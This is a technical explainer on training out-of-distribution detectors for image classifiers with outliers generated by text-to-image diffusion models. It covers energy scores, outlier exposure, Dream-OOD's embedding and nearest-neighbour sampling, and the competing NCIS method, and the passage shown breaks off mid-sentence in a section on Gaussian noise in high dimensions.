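# Training out-of-distribution detectors on outliers generated by diffusion models

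## Out-of-distribution detection, outlier exposure and text-to-image diffusion

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a trained model does not come from the distribution of its training data. For an image classifier, such an input is usually a picture that shows none of the classes it can name. For example, in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) gave a photograph of a house number to a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The network assigned one of its ten classes a probability of 0.99, almost as high as the 1.0 it assigned for a genuine CIFAR-10 photograph.

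This happens partly because a standard classifier divides a total probability of 1 among its known classes and has no option for "none of these". The error can cause harm in a medical or driving system. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows an object detector for road scenes labelling a moose, with high confidence, as one of its known object types. One remedy is to add unfamiliar pictures to the training data, so that the network learns to respond to them differently. Collecting such pictures is laborious, and since 2023 researchers have also generated them with text-to-image diffusion models, which produce pictures from written descriptions. This line of work starts with Dream-OOD, a method from the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

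### Scores and thresholds

An OOD detector computes a numerical score for each input and compares it with a threshold. It classifies inputs on one side as in-distribution (ID), meaning from the same distribution and classes as the training data, and inputs on the other side as OOD. Engineers normally set the threshold using only ID data, so that a high fraction of it (typically 95%) is classified as ID, because they don't have a sample of the outliers that the detector will encounter later.

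The two scores that matter most for what follows both start from the logits, the raw numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ that a classifier with $K$ classes computes for an input $x$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

The older score is the largest of these probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a baseline and warned against reading it as a level of confidence. Their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential, which turns a modest lead of one logit over the rest into a probability near 1.

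The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed as a replacement, uses only the denominator of the softmax fraction:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}$$

High energy marks an unfamiliar input. A made-up case with three classes shows how the two scores can part ways:

| Picture | Logits | Maximum softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 9, 3, 1 | 0.997 | −9.00 |
| OOD | 5, −1, −3 | 0.997 | −5.00 |

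The second row is the first with 4 subtracted from every logit. The subtraction cancels in the softmax fraction, so both pictures get the same probabilities. The energy rises by exactly 4, and a threshold at −7 separates the two. The real house number behaved in much the same way, with an energy of −7.11 against −11.19 for the CIFAR-10 photograph. (Many papers, including that of Liu and colleagues, threshold the negative energy, so that ID inputs get the higher number.)

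Liu and colleagues justify the score with energy-based models, in which the probability density of an input is proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$, so rare inputs have high energy. Ordinary training tends to lower the energy of each training image because it raises the image's correct logit. But adding the same constant to all of an image's logits changes its energy without changing the training loss, so the loss doesn't determine the energy. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether unfamiliar images get higher energies.

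### Measuring a detector

Such experiments usually report FPR95 and AUROC. For example, a detector might give twenty ID images scores of 4, 7 and eighteen values above 10, and five OOD images scores of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, where a higher score means "more in-distribution".

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold lets 95% of ID inputs through, so lower is better. In the example, nineteen of the twenty ID images must pass, so the threshold is 7 and the detector wrongly rejects the ID image that scored 4. Of the five OOD images, only the one that scored 9 passes, so FPR95 is 20%.

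AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. The example has 20 × 5 = 100 such pairs. The 18 high-scoring ID images score higher than all five OOD images, which accounts for 90 pairs. The ID image with a score of 7 scores higher than four OOD images, and the one with a score of 4 scores higher than two. The ID image therefore scores higher in 96 of the 100 pairs, so AUROC is 96%. Random scoring would give 50% on average.

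A detector with an AUROC of 96% can still accept one outlier in five, so it helps to read the two figures together. Neither figure depends on how often outliers occur in use, and Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that AUROC is a poor guide when one group greatly outnumbers the other.

The softmax baseline does better on these measures than one might expect. The digit classifier that gave noise a 91% top probability still separates noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because most real digits score even higher. The energy score improves on the baseline, but unevenly. Using a CIFAR-10 classifier trained only on ID data, Liu and colleagues cut the average FPR95 across six sets of OOD images from 51.0% to 33.0%, which still let a third of the outliers through. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and on images of textures it fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

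### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, changed the training and left the score alone. Their classifier receives two streams of images, the labelled ID data and a set of auxiliary outliers, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[H(\mathcal{U};\, p(\cdot \mid x'))\big].$$

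The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$ and the classifier's output on an outlier $x'$. This term is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, which is 0.1 for CIFAR-10. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the image experiments. At test time, the detector thresholds the maximum softmax probability as before.

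To test whether the method works on kinds of outlier absent from training, Hendrycks and colleagues kept training and test outliers separate. Average AUROC still rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers also became better at detecting emojis. (That paper's FPR95 is the reverse of the definition above: it measures false alarms on ID images when the detector catches 95% of outliers.) Liu and colleagues measured FPR95 in the usual direction. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure lowered the average from 51.0% with the plain softmax score to 8.5%, and a variant that pushes the energies of ID images and outliers apart lowered it to 3.3%.

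The choice of outliers matters a lot. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) had earlier used a very similar loss on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with house numbers as the only outliers. The network learned to detect house numbers but not outliers in general. AUROC rose from 46.6% to 99.9% on house numbers but fell from 40.7% to 34.8% on photographs of scenes.

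Hendrycks and colleagues found that the variety of outliers matters more than their number. When they used CIFAR-100 classes as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, thirty classes worked clearly better than ten, but going beyond fifty gave almost no further improvement. Cutting their main outlier collection to 50,000 images reduced detection performance very little.

That collection was 80 Million Tiny Images, which its makers had scraped from the web. Hendrycks and colleagues first removed every picture that also appears in CIFAR. For classifiers of larger images they used ImageNet-22K, which has some 22,000 classes, after removing the images of the standard 1,000-class ImageNet. This cleaning is the awkward part of the method, because any cat picture left among the outliers for a cat classifier trains the network to give cats a low score. Someone therefore has to check the collection against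 the list of classes, and do so again whenever the list changes. For a specialised domain, a sufficiently diverse collection may not exist. Du (2025), whose doctoral thesis *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* covers both VOS and Dream-OOD, adds that the space of possible outliers is so large that collecting labelled examples of it is prohibitively expensive.

An easy substitute would be to distort the ID images themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this by adding noise to images and using the results as outliers, but the classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and detected new outliers no better than before. If every outlier has the same noise pattern and no ID image does, the network can reduce the second term of the objective by detecting the noise, without learning anything about what the pictures show. Text classifiers had a related problem,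 and there Hendrycks and colleagues got better detectors by preprocessing the outliers to look more like the ID data. It seems that a useful synthetic outlier has to differ from the training images in content but resemble them in everything else.

### Synthetic outliers before diffusion models

The idea of generating outliers is older than deep image classifiers. Steinbuss and Böhm (2020), in *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones*, survey a large literature on the subject. The most common use they found is to turn a problem with one known class into an ordinary two-class problem, in which a classifier learns to distinguish genuine data from generated data. They also identify the basic difficulty, which is that outliers can deviate from normal data in infinitely many ways. Anyone designing a method therefore has to choose which deviations to sample.

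Lee and colleagues chose outliers close to the training data. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network on two clusters of points in a plane, along with 100 outliers. When the outliers were scattered over the whole plane, the network stayed overconfident in regions near the clusters. When all 100 came from a smaller box around the clusters, the network was confident only where the real data lay, and its confidence was low even outside the box.

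To get the same effect with images, Lee and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. A normal GAN imitates the training data, so they added a term that rewards the generator for images on which the classifier's output is close to uniform. The discriminator keeps the images near the training data while the new term pushes them away from the known classes, so the generated images should lie at the edge of the training data. They trained the classifier and generator in alternation. On handwritten digits, the generator produced shapes that look less like digits than an ordinary GAN's output, along with some new digit-like figures.

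Training with the GAN lowered FPR95 from 86.0% to 60.9% for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested with scene photographs as the outliers. However, Lee and colleagues had tuned their settings on 1,000 images from each set of test outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues ran the published code with its default settings and used one network for all the test sets. The GAN then raised average AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 88.1% to 89.6%, while fine-tuning the same network on real outliers raised it to 97.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues left larger images out of the comparison because GANs of this type could not generate them stably.

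VOS, short for "virtual outlier synthesis", avoids images altogether. Its outliers are points in feature space, the space of vectors that a network computes in its second-to-last layer, just before the logits. These vectors have far fewer dimensions than the images, which makes sampling easier. The procedure runs during training:

1. For each class, collect the feature vectors of recent training examples (1,000 per class in the main experiments).
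2. Fit a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud, to each class. Every class has its own mean $\mu_k$, and all share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$.
3. Draw 10,000 random vectors from each Gaussian and keep the least likely one. It lies in the tail, on the outskirts of the class.
4. Pass the kept vectors through the network's last layer to get their logits, and train the network to give them high energy and the real examples low energy.

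On CIFAR-10, VOS lowered the average FPR95 to 24.9%, compared with 33.0% for the energy score on an ordinarily trained network of the same design. GAN outliers gave 37.3% on that design and 83.7% on another, so the concern about instability was justified. In the object-detection experiments, however, plain Gaussian noise in feature space, not fitted to the classes, reached an AUROC of 86.0%, against 88.7% for VOS and 83.7% for the GAN. Much of the benefit may come from having any outliers in feature space, and the rest from choosing the tail carefully.

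VOS also assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. A 2023 successor called NPOS drops this assumption and uses distances between neighbouring vectors instead. Both methods are also limited because their outliers are feature vectors, lists of numbers that nobody can look at as pictures. The network computes features from pixels but cannot turn features back into pixels. Many different pictures can share nearly the same features, and a vector drawn at random may not correspond to any picture. Nobody can therefore inspect a sampled "outlier" for the class *hen* to see whether it has the features of an unusual hen, so the check for overlap that makes real outlier sets expensive is impossible. The vectors also enter the network at its last layer, after all the layers that process the image. *Dream the Impossible* (Du et al., 2023), which introduced Dream-OOD, gives both limitations as reasons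 to return to pixels, since people can look at a generated picture and it carries fine-grained detail that a feature vector lacks.

### How Stable Diffusion makes a picture from a prompt

By 2023, text-to-image diffusion models could produce photorealistic pictures of almost anything. Dream-OOD uses Stable Diffusion, an openly available model of the type that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues developed in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Three parts of Stable Diffusion matter for generating outliers.

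The first is an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and the decoder turns a latent back into an image with little visible loss. Generation takes place entirely in the space of latents, which saves a great deal of computation.

The second part is the denoiser. In training, the program takes the latent of a real picture, picks a random step $t$, and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$, more of it for larger $t$. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ sees the noisy latent $z_t$ and the text $c$ that goes with the picture, and learns to predict the noise by minimising

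$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\big].$$

To generate a picture, the program starts from a latent of pure noise. It applies the denoiser repeatedly, removing a little of the predicted noise each time, and then the decoder converts the clean latent into pixels. Different starting noise gives different pictures for the same text.

The text enters through the third part. A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table gives each token a vector, called its token embedding. A text encoder, which Stable Diffusion takes from a model called CLIP, then adjusts these vectors to account for the rest of the prompt. The denoiser uses the adjusted vectors through cross-attention. At each location in the latent, it computes how relevant each token is and mixes in information from the tokens accordingly. In "a photo of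 a hen", the vector for "hen" largely determines what appears.

The generator can accept a vector that doesn't belong to any real word. *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022) uses this in a technique called textual inversion, which adds a placeholder word and adjusts its embedding until prompts containing it reproduce a particular object shown in a few photographs.

One further device, classifier-free guidance, makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. During training the text is sometimes left blank, so the same denoiser also learns to work without it. At generation time the program runs the denoiser twice per step, once with the text and once with the blank $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference:

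$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

With $w = 1$ this is the ordinary prediction. Larger values of $w$ push the picture harder towards what the text describes. Some of these components are different in newer generators. *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) describes a shift to transformer denoisers and, in several models, to much larger text encoders. Dream-OOD used Stable Diffusion version 1.4, which belongs to the earlier generation.

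### The missing prompt

A text-to-image diffusion model could supply outliers that people can inspect, but it is hard to know what prompts to write. The names of the known classes produce pictures of those classes, and guidance pushes the images to match the prompt. A detector needs outliers that its builders did not foresee, and as the Dream-OOD paper (Du et al.) points out, it is hard to describe something in words without knowing what it looks like. Outliers close to the known classes are the hardest to describe, because something that is nearly a jellyfish, for example, may have no name.

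An obvious workaround is to prompt with the names of classes outside the training set. Du and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, by using the other 900 class names as prompts and generating as many images as for their own method, Dream-OOD. The resulting detector had an average AUROC of 87.8%, compared with 90.0% for the maximum softmax score on a classifier trained without outliers and 92.0% for Dream-OOD. This suggests that photorealistic images generated from a long list of nouns are not enough to improve detection. However, Du and colleagues were evaluating an alternative to their own method and tried only one list of names, so better prompts might still help.

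The generator can also take inputs other than words. The vectors for the known class names lie in a continuous space, and most of the points around them correspond to no word. Du and colleagues tried to find useful outliers among those points, using only the training images and their class names.

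## Learning an image space that matches the diffusion model's text embeddings

The token embedding of a class name is a single point, which gives no idea of how much the training pictures of the class vary or where that variation ends. Du and colleagues therefore give every training picture its own point in the same space. Dream-OOD as a whole has four steps:

1. Train an image encoder that maps each training picture to a vector aligned with the token embedding of its class name.
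2. Find training vectors in sparsely populated regions and draw new vectors around them.
3. Put each new vector into a prompt in place of the class name, and generate a picture from it with Stable Diffusion.
4. Train a classifier on the real and generated pictures together, so that it learns to tell them apart.

Generating 1,000 pictures per class gives 100,000 outliers for a set of 100 classes. The encoder from step 1 is used only to make outliers, and a separate network, the classifier in step 4, detects them. Step 1 still matters a great deal, because the "sparsely populated regions" of step 2 depend on how the encoder arranges the pictures. If it arranges them badly, the later steps will produce outliers from the wrong regions.

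### The alignment loss

The encoder $h_\theta$ is a ResNet-34, a standard image network of moderate size. It turns a picture $x$ into a vector with as many coordinates as a token embedding, so that one can later stand in for the other. Dividing this vector by its length gives $z = h_\theta(x)/\lVert h_\theta(x)\rVert$, a point on the unit sphere. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log \frac{\exp(\mathcal{T}(y)^\top z/t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\mathcal{T}(y_j)^\top z/t)}\right],$$

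where $\mathcal{T}(y)$ is the token embedding of class $y$ and $t$ is a constant called the temperature, which Du and colleagues set to 0.1.

This is the loss of an ordinary classifier with fixed class weights. A classifier's last layer has a weight vector for each class, and the logit is the inner product of that vector with the image's features. Training normally adjusts these vectors, but here they stay fixed at the token embeddings. Training updates only the encoder, which arranges the image features around directions from Stable Diffusion's vocabulary.

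For example, suppose a picture shows a hen and the only two classes are *hen* and *jellyfish*, whose token embeddings both have length 1. If $z$ has an inner product of 0.9 with the *hen* vector and 0.7 with the *jellyfish* vector, dividing by 0.1 gives logits of 9 and 7. The probability of *hen* is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. Training reduces the loss further by turning $z$ to widen the gap between the two inner products.

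The low temperature is necessary because inner products of unit vectors lie between −1 and 1. With $t = 1$, the same picture would get a probability of only 0.55. With a hundred classes, even a picture that scored 1 for its own class and −1 for all the others would get only about 0.07, so the loss would stay high however good the encoder was.

Du and colleagues write $\mathcal{T}(y)$ both for the representation of a whole prompt, such as "A high-quality photo of a hen", and for the token embedding of the class name alone. *BOOD* (2025), which describes a later method with the same decoding step, uses separate symbols for the two. The alignment loss uses the token embedding, which is one component of the prompt's representation and the only one that the outlier vector replaces.

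Using one vector per class is a problem when a class name has several words. *FodFoM* (2024), which presents a competing method, lists this as a failure of Dream-OOD and avoids it by using full captions and CLIP's existing text encoder. Dream-OOD must be able to handle some of these names, since Du and colleagues also report results on CIFAR-100, which has classes such as *pickup truck* and *maple tree*. One could average the vectors of the words in a name or use just one of them, though the vector for "tree" alone can't separate CIFAR-100's five kinds of tree.

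### The von Mises–Fisher reading

Du and colleagues justify the loss with a probability model. The von Mises–Fisher distribution is the counterpart of a round Gaussian for points on a sphere. Its density for class $c$ is

$$p(z;\mu_c,\kappa) = Z_m(\kappa)\,\exp(\kappa\,\mu_c^\top z),$$

where $\mu_c$ is a vector of length 1 that marks the centre of the class, $\kappa$ sets how strongly the density concentrates there, and $Z_m(\kappa)$ is a constant that makes the total probability in $m$ dimensions equal to 1. With $\kappa = 0$ the distribution is uniform over the sphere.

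Suppose now that all classes are equally common and share the same $\kappa$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a point $z$ belongs to class $c$ is the density of $c$ at $z$ divided by the sum of all the class densities there. The constant $Z_m(\kappa)$ cancels, which leaves

$$P(y=c\mid z) = \frac{\exp(\kappa\,\mu_c^\top z)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\kappa\,\mu_j^\top z)}.$$

This is the fraction inside the alignment loss, with the token embeddings as centres and $\kappa = 1/t = 10$. In the example, the density of the *hen* class at the picture's position is $e^{2} \approx 7.4$ times that of the *jellyfish* class.

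The centres and $\kappa$ are fixed here, whereas in ordinary statistics one would fit the centres to fixed data. Training instead changes the encoder, which can raise the density of a picture by turning its vector towards the centre. Du and colleagues conclude that the loss promotes compact clusters, one for each class, and show such clusters in a two-dimensional plot of the learned vectors. Compact clusters help with step 2 because they make it easier to identify the training pictures on the edge.

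The value of $\kappa$ alone doesn't make the clusters compact. Token embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 coordinates, and in that many dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies almost at right angles to any given direction. Random draws from a von Mises–Fisher distribution with $\kappa = 10$ would have an average inner product of only about 0.013 with its centre, so the distribution is close to uniform. If the learned clusters are tight, it is because the encoder has packed the images much more closely than this distribution would.

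The reading also assumes that the centres have length 1. The loss normalises $z$ but not $\mathcal{T}(y)$, and Du's thesis repeats both formulas in this form. The token embeddings evidently don't have length 1, because in step 3 Du and colleagues multiply each sampled vector by the length of the original token embedding to restore its magnitude. Writing $\mathcal{T}(y)$ as its length times a unit vector $\mu_y$ shows what changes:

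$$\frac{\mathcal{T}(y)^\top z}{t} = \frac{\lVert\mathcal{T}(y)\rVert}{t}\;\mu_y^\top z.$$

The concentration is therefore $\lVert\mathcal{T}(y)\rVert/t$ rather than $1/t$. If every token embedding had length 0.5, $\kappa$ would be 5, and the hen picture's probability would fall from 0.88 to 0.73 with all the angles unchanged, which is equivalent to changing the temperature. Unequal lengths are a bigger problem for the derivation, because each class then has its own $\kappa$ and the constants $Z_m$ no longer cancel. They also favor classes with long vectors. If the *jellyfish* vector had length 1.5, its inner product with the hen picture would be 1.05, more than the 0.9 for *hen*, even though the picture is closer in direction to *hen*. The encoder can compensate by turning the picture further, so clusters should still form, but the probability model no longer describes the loss exactly.

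The loss also doesn't fully match the goal of placing pictures near their class names. It depends on the probability of the class given the picture, which involves only differences between inner products. A picture of a hen therefore has to match "hen" better than the other names on the list, but it doesn't have to end up at the vector for "hen". For example, if two classes have token embeddings of length 1 that lie 60° apart, a picture placed exactly on its own class vector has inner products of 1 and 0.5, a difference of 0.5. The loss is lowest at a point 60° from the picture's own class vector and 120° from the other, where the inner products are 0.5 and −0.5 and the difference is 1. In practice the pull towards that point is weak, since a difference of 0.5 already gives a probability above 0.99 at this temperature.

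### The misalignment objection

Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024), in *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raise a more basic objection. The training does not ensure that Stable Diffusion would draw a given picture from its class name's vector, even if the picture lies very close to that vector in the encoder's space. The diffusion model may therefore draw something outside the class from a vector that is ID in the encoder's space, or an ordinary hen from one that is an outlier there.

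The form of the loss supports this. Step 1 does not use the denoiser, so the encoder gets only the fixed class vectors from Stable Diffusion. ImageNet-100 has 100 of these vectors in 768 dimensions, so at least 668 directions are at right angles to all of them. Because $z$ has a fixed length, moving it along any of these directions slightly reduces its alignment. The loss does not favor any of these directions over the others, but the denoiser may well respond to them very differently.

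Doorenbos and colleagues also criticise Dream-OOD for fitting a spherical Gaussian to the embeddings of each class, when there is no evidence that the useful vectors form such a shape. But Du and colleagues describe a sampler that uses nearest-neighbour distances to pick training vectors at the edge and adds Gaussian noise around each of them, without fitting a distribution to the class. Doorenbos and colleagues even label this sampler "NPOS" in their experiments, after the nearest-neighbour method it came from. The criticism is partly valid for step 1, where the loss draws the pictures of a class towards a single region whether or not the vectors that produce such pictures form a round cluster. The misalignment objection doesn't depend on this criticism.

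The Dream-OOD paper gives some indirect evidence of how bad the misalignment is. In an extension called Dream-ID, Du and colleagues used the same space to generate more pictures of the known classes. They chose training vectors in densely populated regions, added a small amount of noise, decoded the results, and gave each picture the label of the vector it came from. Adding these pictures to the training data raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 87.3% to 88.5%, while adding the same number of pictures generated from ordinary prompts with the class name raised it only to 87.7%.

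If vectors from the middle of the *hen* cluster had often decoded into something other than hens, the wrong labels should have hurt accuracy. Du and colleagues also found that the Dream-ID pictures resemble the training data, whereas prompts with the class name tend to produce pictures of one prominent object. The encoder's vectors therefore seem to carry information about the dataset that the class name lacks, and Stable Diffusion can use at least some of it. However, this evidence only covers the middle of the clusters, and outliers come from the edges, where there are fewer training pictures to align the two spaces.

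### Embedding pictures with the diffusion model itself

Doorenbos and colleagues remove the separate encoder. Their method, NCIS (Non-Linear Class-wise Invariant Sampling), finds a vector for each training picture by asking which vector would help the diffusion model to reconstruct it. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\hat{x}_t, t, e)\rVert^2\big] + R(e, e_y)$$

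over the vector $e$, where $\hat{x}_t$ is the picture with noise $\epsilon$ mixed in, $e_y$ is the token embedding of its class name, and $t$ is once again the diffusion step, not the temperature. The first term is the loss that Stable Diffusion minimised in its own training. There, the text was given and the network learned. Here, the network is fixed and the vector changes. The second term keeps $e$ close to the class name.

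For a picture of a hen, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set $e$ to the token embedding of "hen".
2. Make a batch of 32 noisy versions of the picture, with varying amounts of noise, and run the denoiser on them with $e$ as the condition.
3. Measure the error in the predicted noise, calculate how it depends on $e$, and move $e$ a small distance in the direction that reduces the error.
4. Repeat the last two operations until $e$ has moved three times, and store the result as the picture's embedding.

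$R$ has no explicit formula. Starting $e$ at the class name and stopping after three updates serves the same purpose, because $e$ can't move far. Doorenbos and colleagues interpret the result as a maximum a posteriori estimate, meaning the vector that best combines how likely Stable Diffusion is to generate the image from it with how plausible the vector was before seeing the image. Three updates probably don't reach that optimum, so this interpretation is better read as motivating the procedure than as describing it exactly. Still, each update uses the denoiser's errors, which are unavailable to Dream-OOD's encoder.

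The technique is similar to textual inversion, which finds one vector that captures a particular object. NCIS instead computes a vector for every training image and uses all of them to map the region from which Stable Diffusion generates images of the class. Each embedding can therefore be rough, as long as together they have the right shape. Finding these embeddings takes far more computation than passing the images through an encoder.

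To test the new embeddings, Doorenbos and colleagues swapped components one at a time on CIFAR-100, training with 6,400 generated outliers each time. The table shows the average FPR95 over five sets of OOD images. Every run in the table used the same method to resize the generated images.

| Picture embeddings | Method of sampling outliers | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-OOD | Nearest neighbours | 33.5% |
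| Dream-OOD | Linear | 29.5% |
| NCIS | Linear | 20.2% |
| NCIS | Non-linear | 18.6% |

The linear sampler finds combinations of coordinates that barely vary within a class and draws outliers that depart from their usual values. The full NCIS method uses the non-linear sampler. Only the embeddings differ between the second and third rows, and FPR95 falls from 29.5% to 20.2%, so the detector accepts about a third fewer outliers. The two changes of sampler had smaller effects, of 4.0 and 1.6 points.

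This is good evidence that the choice of embedding matters, but less direct evidence that misalignment was the reason. NCIS embeddings start at the class name and stay near it, so the outliers made from them may be closer to the known classes. Doorenbos and colleagues found in another experiment that outliers closer to the training data generally improve detection, until they become too similar to it. Either explanation fits the pictures they show. The CIFAR-100 outliers that Du and colleagues released bear little resemblance to the classes they came from, while the NCIS outliers include a leopard-print boot for *leopard* and a green clay hamster for *hamster*.

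Measuring how well the denoiser reconstructs training pictures from each kind of embedding would help to separate the two explanations, as would comparing outliers at matched distances from the class. The ablation also covers only CIFAR-100, whose pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, and doesn't combine NCIS embeddings with the nearest-neighbour sampler that Dream-OOD uses.

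## Sampling where training images are rare, and why such outliers help

Step 2 of Dream-OOD picks new points at the edges of the encoder's clusters. It uses the sampler from NPOS, the successor to VOS that Tao, Du and colleagues introduced in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023).

### The sampler step by step

1. For each training embedding $z'$, find its $k$-th nearest neighbour $z_{(k)}$ among the training embeddings $\mathbb{Z}$ and compute the k-NN distance $d_k(z', \mathbb{Z}) = \lVert z' - z_{(k)} \rVert$.
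2. Keep the embeddings with the largest distances. These are the boundary anchors.
3. Around each anchor $z_i$, draw several candidates $v \sim \mathcal{N}(z_i, \sigma^2 I)$, which means adding independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every coordinate.
4. Compute the k-NN distance of each candidate to the training embeddings, keep the candidate with the largest one, and discard the rest.

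For example, take training embeddings at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 7 on a line, with $k = 2$. Their distances to the second-nearest neighbour are 2, 1, 1, 2 and 5, so the point at 7 becomes the anchor. Suppose the noise gives candidates at 6.2, 7.5 and 8.1. The second-nearest training point to each is the one at 3, and the distances are 3.2, 4.5 and 5.1, so the sampler keeps 8.1.

"Boundary" is a loose term. When Tao and colleagues trained a network from scratch on ImageNet-100, they stored 1,000 embeddings per class, set $k$ to 400 and used 300 anchors per class, so 30% of each class's stored embeddings counted as its boundary.

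With $k$ this large, the k-NN distance also depends little on a point's immediate surroundings. In a compact cluster, nearly all of the 400 nearest neighbours belong to the same class, so the distance is the radius of a ball around the point that holds about 40% of the class. Two or three odd pictures that lie close together still get large distances, which they would not with $k = 1$. This may be why the exact value of $k$ hardly matters. Du and colleagues found that varying it from 100 to 500 had little effect on detection on ImageNet-100, where a class has at most 1,300 training pictures, and Tao and colleagues had found the same for NPOS over that range.

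### In what sense these samples are unlikely

Both papers describe the sampled vectors as coming from a "low-likelihood" region. Tao and colleagues define this with a level set, the region where the density of the ID data is at most some threshold $\beta$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \{x : p_{\text{in}}(x) \le \beta\}, \qquad \int_{\mathcal{L}} p_{\text{in}}(x)\,dx = 0.05.$$

The second condition fixes $\beta$ so that 5% of ID data fall in the region. In principle, one could sample from the region by rejection, choosing a training embedding at random, adding Gaussian noise, and accepting the result only if the estimated density there is below $\beta$. Most candidates would be rejected, so the practical sampler starts from anchors that already lie in sparse places. It also replaces the density with the k-NN distance, which Tao and colleagues call a "heuristic surrogate".

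The connection between the two is a standard estimate. If the $k$-th neighbour among $n$ points in $m$ dimensions lies at distance $r$, the density is roughly

$$\hat{p}(z) = \frac{k}{n\,V_m\,r^m},$$

where $V_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. A larger distance means a lower density. The numbers themselves mean little in high dimensions, however. The sphere in Dream-OOD's space has 767 dimensions, so a distance 10% larger would lower the estimated density by a factor of more than $10^{31}$. The sampler only uses the ranking of the distances, so it avoids this problem, but it cannot tell how improbable any particular sample is.

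The definition is also odd because rejection sampling targets the ID density restricted to its sparsest 5%, so every exact sample would be an unusual ID example rather than an outlier. In practice, samples fall outside the ID data only because of the Gaussian noise, so the amount of noise is very important.

### Comparison with the tail of a fitted Gaussian

VOS, which samples the tail of a Gaussian fitted to each class, works if the class has that shape. Suppose that a class consists of two equal groups, centred at −3 and 3 on a line, each with a standard deviation of 1. A Gaussian fitted to the whole class peaks at 0, so VOS would treat a vector there as the most typical member of the class, although the true density at 0 is about 45 times lower than at the centre of either group. A k-NN sampler can identify this gap as sparse, provided that a training image lies in or near it to serve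 as an anchor.

Tao and colleagues compared the two samplers by fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet-100. They also varied the classification loss, because NPOS normally uses one that, much like the alignment loss in Dream-OOD, pulls each class into a compact cluster around the text embedding of its name. The table shows the average FPR95 over four sets of OOD images.

| Sampler | Ordinary loss | Compact-cluster loss |
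|---|---|---|
| Fitted Gaussians | 19.2% | 15.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 17.9% | 5.8% |

The nearest-neighbour sampler has a clear advantage in the right-hand column, where only the sampler differs. With the ordinary loss, its advantage shrinks to about a point, and that comparison isolates the sampler less well because the Gaussian version also used VOS's own outlier loss and score. The sampler's benefit therefore seems to depend on how the encoder has arranged the data. It also depends on the dataset. With the compact-cluster loss on the full 1,000-class ImageNet, nearest neighbours gave an FPR95 of 37.9% against 41.3% for Gaussians, but both had an AUROC of 91.2%, and the Gaussians did better on two of the four test sets.

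Gaussians may work poorly partly because of the features they are fitted to. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) studies detectors that fit Gaussians to a network's features and score a test image by its distance from those Gaussians. Their performance varies a lot between networks, which the paper traces to strong variation in the lengths of the feature vectors. Dividing each vector by its length makes the features fit the Gaussian assumption better, and it improved detection consistently across 44 models. This suggests that a Gaussian sampler on well-normalised features might be a stronger competitor than the original VOS, although the paper's result is for detectors rather than outlier generators. Both NPOS and Dream-OOD normalise the embeddings before computing distances.

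### Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions

In two or three dimensions, adding a little noise to a point gives another point nearby. In 768 dimensions a small amount of noise per coordinate adds up to a large displacement. The expected squared length of the noise is $768\sigma^2$. The noise is also nearly at right angles to the anchor, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the length of the sum and its cosine with the anchor:

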